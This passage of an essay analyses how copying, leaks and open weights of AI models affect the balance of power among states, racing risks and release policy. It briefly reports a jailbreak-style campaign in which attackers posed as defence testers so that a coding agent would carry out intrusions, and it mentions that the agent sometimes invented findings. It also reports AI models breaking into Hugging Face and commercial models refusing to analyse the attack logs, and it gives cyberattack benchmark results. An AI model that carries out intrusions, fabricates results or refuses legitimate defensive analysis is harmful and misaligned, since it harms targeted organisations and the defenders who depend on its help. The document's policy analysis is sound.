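C's theft alarms A because it brings C closer to A's level. Yet mutual checking depends on rivals staying close, since A holds back only while the others can together match it. If A could keep its best models to itself for decades, B and C might permanently lose that ability. Easy copying makes that loss less likely, but it also gives models to groups that no state can hold to account, and it may lead developers to take more risks.

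### The case for easy spread

Defenders of easy spread argue that states need comparable strength to check one another, and that copying lets weaker states keep catching up with the leader. No state would then hold a lead long enough to dominate the rest.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin describes a similar historical pattern in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argues that the techniques that make a state dominant spread to other societies, and that the state can slow this but never prevent it. Roman military skills reached the Germanic tribes, and Chinese metalworking reached the Mongols, who later conquered China. Gilpin also lists Greek fire, a secret Byzantine incendiary weapon, among the techniques that nobody could contain, but this example is doubtful because the Byzantines guarded the recipe so well that historians still do not know it.

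Latecomers may even have an advantage, since they can adopt the newest technique without paying for the experiments that led to it. Gilpin quotes Leon Trotsky, who observed that people with bows could switch to rifles without going through the weapons in between. A state that downloads Kimi K3 likewise skips the earlier models.

As its technical advantage shrinks, a dominant state has to spend more to keep its position. Gilpin thought this was happening to the United States, whose technology had spread to its rivals faster than Britain's had. Ten years after his book appeared, the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States became more dominant than before, although the Soviets had copied the American bomb decades earlier.

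Writers on AI have made the same argument about companies and individuals. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that if developers published their code and research findings, a single developer would probably find it harder to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk had given much the same reason for helping to found OpenAI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a related case for open weights, which let anyone adapt a model instead of leaving its developer to decide alone what it may do. They are mostly concerned with businesses, researchers and the public, but a defence ministry would gain the same freedom.

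Each step of this reasoning has a weak point. States do not always need comparable strength to check one another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but attacking North Korea would risk nuclear retaliation.

Copying also does not help every lagging state catch up. Gilpin notes that the medieval Muslim empires made little use of artillery, and that governments in China and Japan kept out advanced weapons because they feared arming the lower classes. A government might restrict a good AI model out of a similar fear of its citizens, although its own agencies could still use it.

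Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. That lead is too short for anyone to conquer a continent with better software, but long enough for a small team to find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks.

In Gilpin's account, a state that rises through diffusion wants to change borders and rules that date from when it was weak, and the dominant state resists. Gilpin finds that when the dominant state failed to restore its position, war settled the dispute. Diffusion could therefore prevent permanent domination and still make the next few decades more violent.

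### Copies that create a balance and copies that destroy one

Whether stealing a model makes the balance of power more even depends on what each state had beforehand. Suppose a state's AI strength is the quality of its best model times its number of chips. The table shows two cases. State A has the best model in both, but state B has the most chips in the second.

| Situation | A | B | C | Result |
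|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the most chips, before any copying | 40 × 1 = 40 | 35 × 0.6 = 21 | 25 × 0.6 = 15 | A outweighs B and C by 40 to 36 |
| A has the most chips, B copies A's model | 40 | 35 × 1 = 35 | 15 | B and C outweigh A by 50 to 40 |
| A has the most chips, the model leaks to everyone | 40 | 35 | 25 × 1 = 25 | B and C outweigh A by 60 to 40 |
| B has the most chips, before any copying | 30 × 1 = 30 | 45 × 0.6 = 27 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | Any two outweigh the third |
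| B has the most chips, B copies A's model | 30 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 12 | B outweighs A and C by 45 to 42 |
| B has the most chips, the model leaks to everyone | 30 | 45 | 15 × 1 = 15 | B equals A and C, 45 to 45 |

Whether B's theft of A's better model creates or destroys a balance of power depends on who has the most chips. If A does, its chips and better model together make it dominant, and B's copy ends that dominance. If B does, A's better model was what kept B in check, so the theft destroys the balance.

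Large states have often gained when a technique spread. Gilpin cites the historian Arnold Toynbee, who noticed that small, inventive states at the centre of a civilisation tend to lose out to large ones at its edge. Macedon and Rome learned techniques from the Greek city-states and then overshadowed them, as France and Spain later did with the city-states of Renaissance Italy.

Bostrom expects something similar in AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so influence follows existing wealth and power more closely. But he adds that if chips are plentiful and only one clever idea is missing, openness gives a small group a better chance of finding that idea and overtaking everyone.

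When every state has the same model, a balance in AI strength exists only if no state has more than half of the chips. The United States has more than half. By Epoch AI's count from customs records, about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went there. If every country obtained the best American model, the United States would still have about 2.6 times the AI strength of all the others combined. If the others' models were half as good, it would have about 5 times as much. Easy spread can therefore reduce American dominance in AI but cannot end it. Other countries would still have to rely mostly on their armies, nuclear weapons and trade to check American power.

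### A leak to everyone and a sale to allies

In both worlds, a leak to everyone is better for the balance than a theft by B alone, because C gains too. In the world where B has the most chips, C's extra three units are just enough for A and C together to match B.

Another advantage of a leak is that everyone knows about it. Suppose A has the most chips and B has secretly copied its model. A's leaders still believe they outweigh B and C by 40 to 36, so they may attack C and find themselves facing 50 units. B's new strength restrains A only if A knows about it. When a developer publishes a model, every government can work out roughly what the others can now do.

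After a leak, however, all three states may depend on the same model with the same flaws. Bostrom warns that AI systems built from shared code could all fail in the same way, in which case none of them could contain the others. Kapoor and colleagues expect more variety from open weights, because users can adapt them for different purposes. But adapting a model may not remove a flaw that nobody has noticed.

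A might instead share the model only with states it trusts, on terms that let it withdraw access. Suppose A has the most chips and lets C run the model on C's own chips, in machines that A can switch off. C's strength rises from 15 to 25, so B and C together have 46 units to A's 40. But they could not use this lead to check A, because if C sided with B, A would switch off the machines and their total would fall back to 36.

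C could still use the model against B. Where B has the most chips and has stolen the model, A's arrangement with C brings their combined total to 45, equal to B's. So a sale that A can revoke strengthens A's alliance but does not restrain A. Bostrom similarly argues that when developers start out open but keep the option of closing later, nobody can take their openness as a promise to share.

The American order of June 2026 showed how abruptly such an arrangement can end. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that even American users lost access to Anthropic's best models, because the company could not quickly tell domestic users from foreign ones.

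Among other measures, Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. If B and C can both turn to an open model with a quality of 0.9, they have 31.5 and 22.5 units. Their total of 54 exceeds A's 40, whether or not A switches anything off. By this calculation, a fallback is worth keeping, and open models restrain the leader more than anything it agrees to rent out.

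### Holders without territory

Mutual checking works on states because they have cities, factories and armies to lose. A criminal group has little that a government could threaten, and investigators may need months to find out who its members are. If such a group obtains the capability, the other holders face another danger without gaining any protection.

Bostrom illustrates this with biotechnology. Suppose it becomes cheap to create a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, and remains very expensive to protect against one. With enough independent holders, someone will eventually release it by accident, in a war, for blackmail or out of a wish to destroy. If each holder had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly risk would be:

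3 holders: 1 − 0.99³ = 3 percent

100 holders: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours spreading power widely, but argues in *d/acc* (2025) that where attack is easier than defence, dispersed power brings a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a "protector" who takes permanent control. If a protector took over, spreading power would have destroyed the balance it was meant to support. Buterin proposes developing defensive technology faster, such as better air filtering against epidemics and software that is hard to break into.

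Kapoor and colleagues question how much open models add to the danger. They propose measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with an open model beyond what they could do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly failed to measure marginal risk. Their review dates from February 2024, when open models were far weaker, so it cannot establish the marginal risk of Kimi K3.

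Skill and computing power still limit who can use the largest models. Few criminal groups own the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, though they could rent enough chips to run one copy for $64 an hour.

Attackers can sometimes use closed models too. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model that it was testing defences, and it did 80 to 90 percent of the detailed work. They got into only a few targets, and had to check the model's findings because it sometimes invented them. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its service. The developer of an open model could not have detected it if the group had run that model on its own chips.

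### Racing between close rivals

Close competition may also make developers careless. Bostrom imagines a finished AI system that needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind if it did. More competitors make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without the safety work.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

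Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, developed a more general version for two states. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is x − s. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state tries to maximise:

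s × P(win) + (1 − η) × s′ × P(lose)

Here s′ is the rival's level of safety. The letter η stands for enmity, or how bad it is to lose. If η is 1, losing is as bad as the disaster, and if it is close to 0, a state hardly minds who wins. The chance of winning depends on the state's lead in performance and on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is:

P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

To see what a theft might do, set m to 4 and assume that both states know each other's capability. The formulas then give:

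| Gap in capability | Enmity (η) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 15 percent |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a gap of 1, the leader can choose full safety and still win 78 percent of the time. If the laggard catches up, both states choose a safety level of one half, and the danger more than triples.

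But easy copying also makes losing less harmful, because the loser can soon have the winner's model. If this halves η, as in the last row, neither state has any reason to cut corners, even though they are equally capable. The outcome depends on whether easy copying does more to narrow the capability gap or to reduce the harm of losing. Nobody has measured η or m for the competition between the United States and China, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

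Other research suggests that a wide gap can be dangerous too. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), an only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a theft could tempt it to do so. But between bitter enemies, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. The laggard then has little to lose by gambling. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect among people playing a simplified race.

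Stolen weights also close the gap less than they do in these models, because A keeps its lead in chips and methods. Sharing methods, which is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, would narrow the gap more.

### Secrecy and agreements

States could avoid a dangerous race by agreeing to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies that share a risk of disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot reliably tell who has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first.

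Easy copying makes such agreements harder to keep. A developer that fears theft has good reason to hide its progress, even from inspectors. Easy copying also creates more parties to watch. If each holder independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 86 percent with three holders and 36 percent with twenty.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American atomic bomb as an example of the effects of secrecy. The US government continued the project partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

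Openness about progress is not necessarily safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks the more they know about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the better team always wins. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge lowers risk compared with secrecy, except when a small lead is almost enough to win.

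Governments could watch chips instead of files. Buterin suggests that industrial AI chips should run only if several international bodies sign a permission each week, and that the permission should cover all such chips or none. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. This could stop the training of new models and most large-scale use of stolen ones. It would do less to stop a thief who needs only a few chips and already has some that run without the permission.

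Easy copying might even make states more willing to sign an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to pause. One of its variables is how much the winner gains, from nothing to everything. A country has less to gain from taking the risk if others will soon copy its model.

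### The same model in attack and defence

Two states with the same model can hurt each other equally but may not be able to protect themselves equally. The same is true of nuclear weapons, and this has probably helped keep the peace between nuclear powers, because each could still retaliate after a first strike. Software flaws are less stabilizing, because a state that finds some in its rival's networks has a reason to strike before the rival repairs them.

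AI has made attacks much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed almost six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model from eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

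Open models still trail closed ones, even in attack. In joint British and American tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 web browser flaws, it never gained full control, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes.

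Most known attacks still exploit ordinary neglect, such as default passwords and outdated software. A state can fix these without a frontier model. Current models also tend to attack noisily, which makes them fairly easy to detect.

Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

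### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

The Hugging Face case appears in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which examines who is delayed when a developer keeps a model closed. Withholding may delay defenders more than the attackers it targets, because a capable adversary may steal the weights, distil the model or find a substitute, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot.

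Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The probability that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting, so if the model is worth q to a group, release adds on average:

q × e^(−λt)

The table applies this to Commey's baseline rates after one year, with q set to 1 for everybody.

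| Group | Substitutes found per year (λ) | Average wait | Added by release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, gain the most. The defenders' advantage is also fragile. In Commey's baseline, the model is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. With those values, adversaries gain 0.43 and defenders gain 0.47. Adversaries would gain more than defenders if the model were worth 29 percent more to them than to defenders.

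Commey then compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The comparison includes the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a published model.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe misuse and slow adversaries | 18 percent |
| Selected defenders first, the public later | Fairly high misuse | 31 percent |
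| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 44 percent |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little misuse | 7 percent |

The shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations with a narrow range and 32 percent with a wide one. Still, each policy is best in some combinations, so neither "always publish" nor "never publish" is right as a general rule.

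Commey chose the rates for illustration, and the measured lag of open-weight models suggests that substitutes may now arrive faster. If an adversary waited four months on average, λ would be 3 a year, and release would add only 0.05 units after a year. A head start would also help defenders less. With a long enough head start, the chance that a defender finishes its repairs before the adversary finds a substitute is μ ÷ (μ + λ), where μ is the defender's repair rate. At Commey's value of 2.5 for μ, raising λ from 0.95 to 3 reduces this chance from 72 to 45 percent. However, Commey warns that a model's lag behind the frontier is not the same as the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute.

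The model makes other simplifying assumptions. The developer keeps to its announced policy, and each group either has an adequate substitute or has none. Groups find substitutes independently, but in reality the release of Kimi K3 gave one to everybody with enough chips on the same day. In the baseline, everyone can also use a published AI model immediately, although a small hospital has no way to run one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

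Commey does not extend this to a balance among states. The model measures policies by their total benefit to society and classes people as attackers or defenders. A state is usually both, and A may see B's defence as preparation for an attack.

Still, suppose B has good spies and engineers and finds substitutes at the adversaries' rate, while C finds them at the defenders' rate. By the same arithmetic, if A withholds its model, C has to wait longer than B for a substitute, and A may need C as an ally against B. But Commey's groups do not form alliances or react to one another's efforts. If A began withholding its models, B might put more spies to work, and λ would no longer be 0.95.
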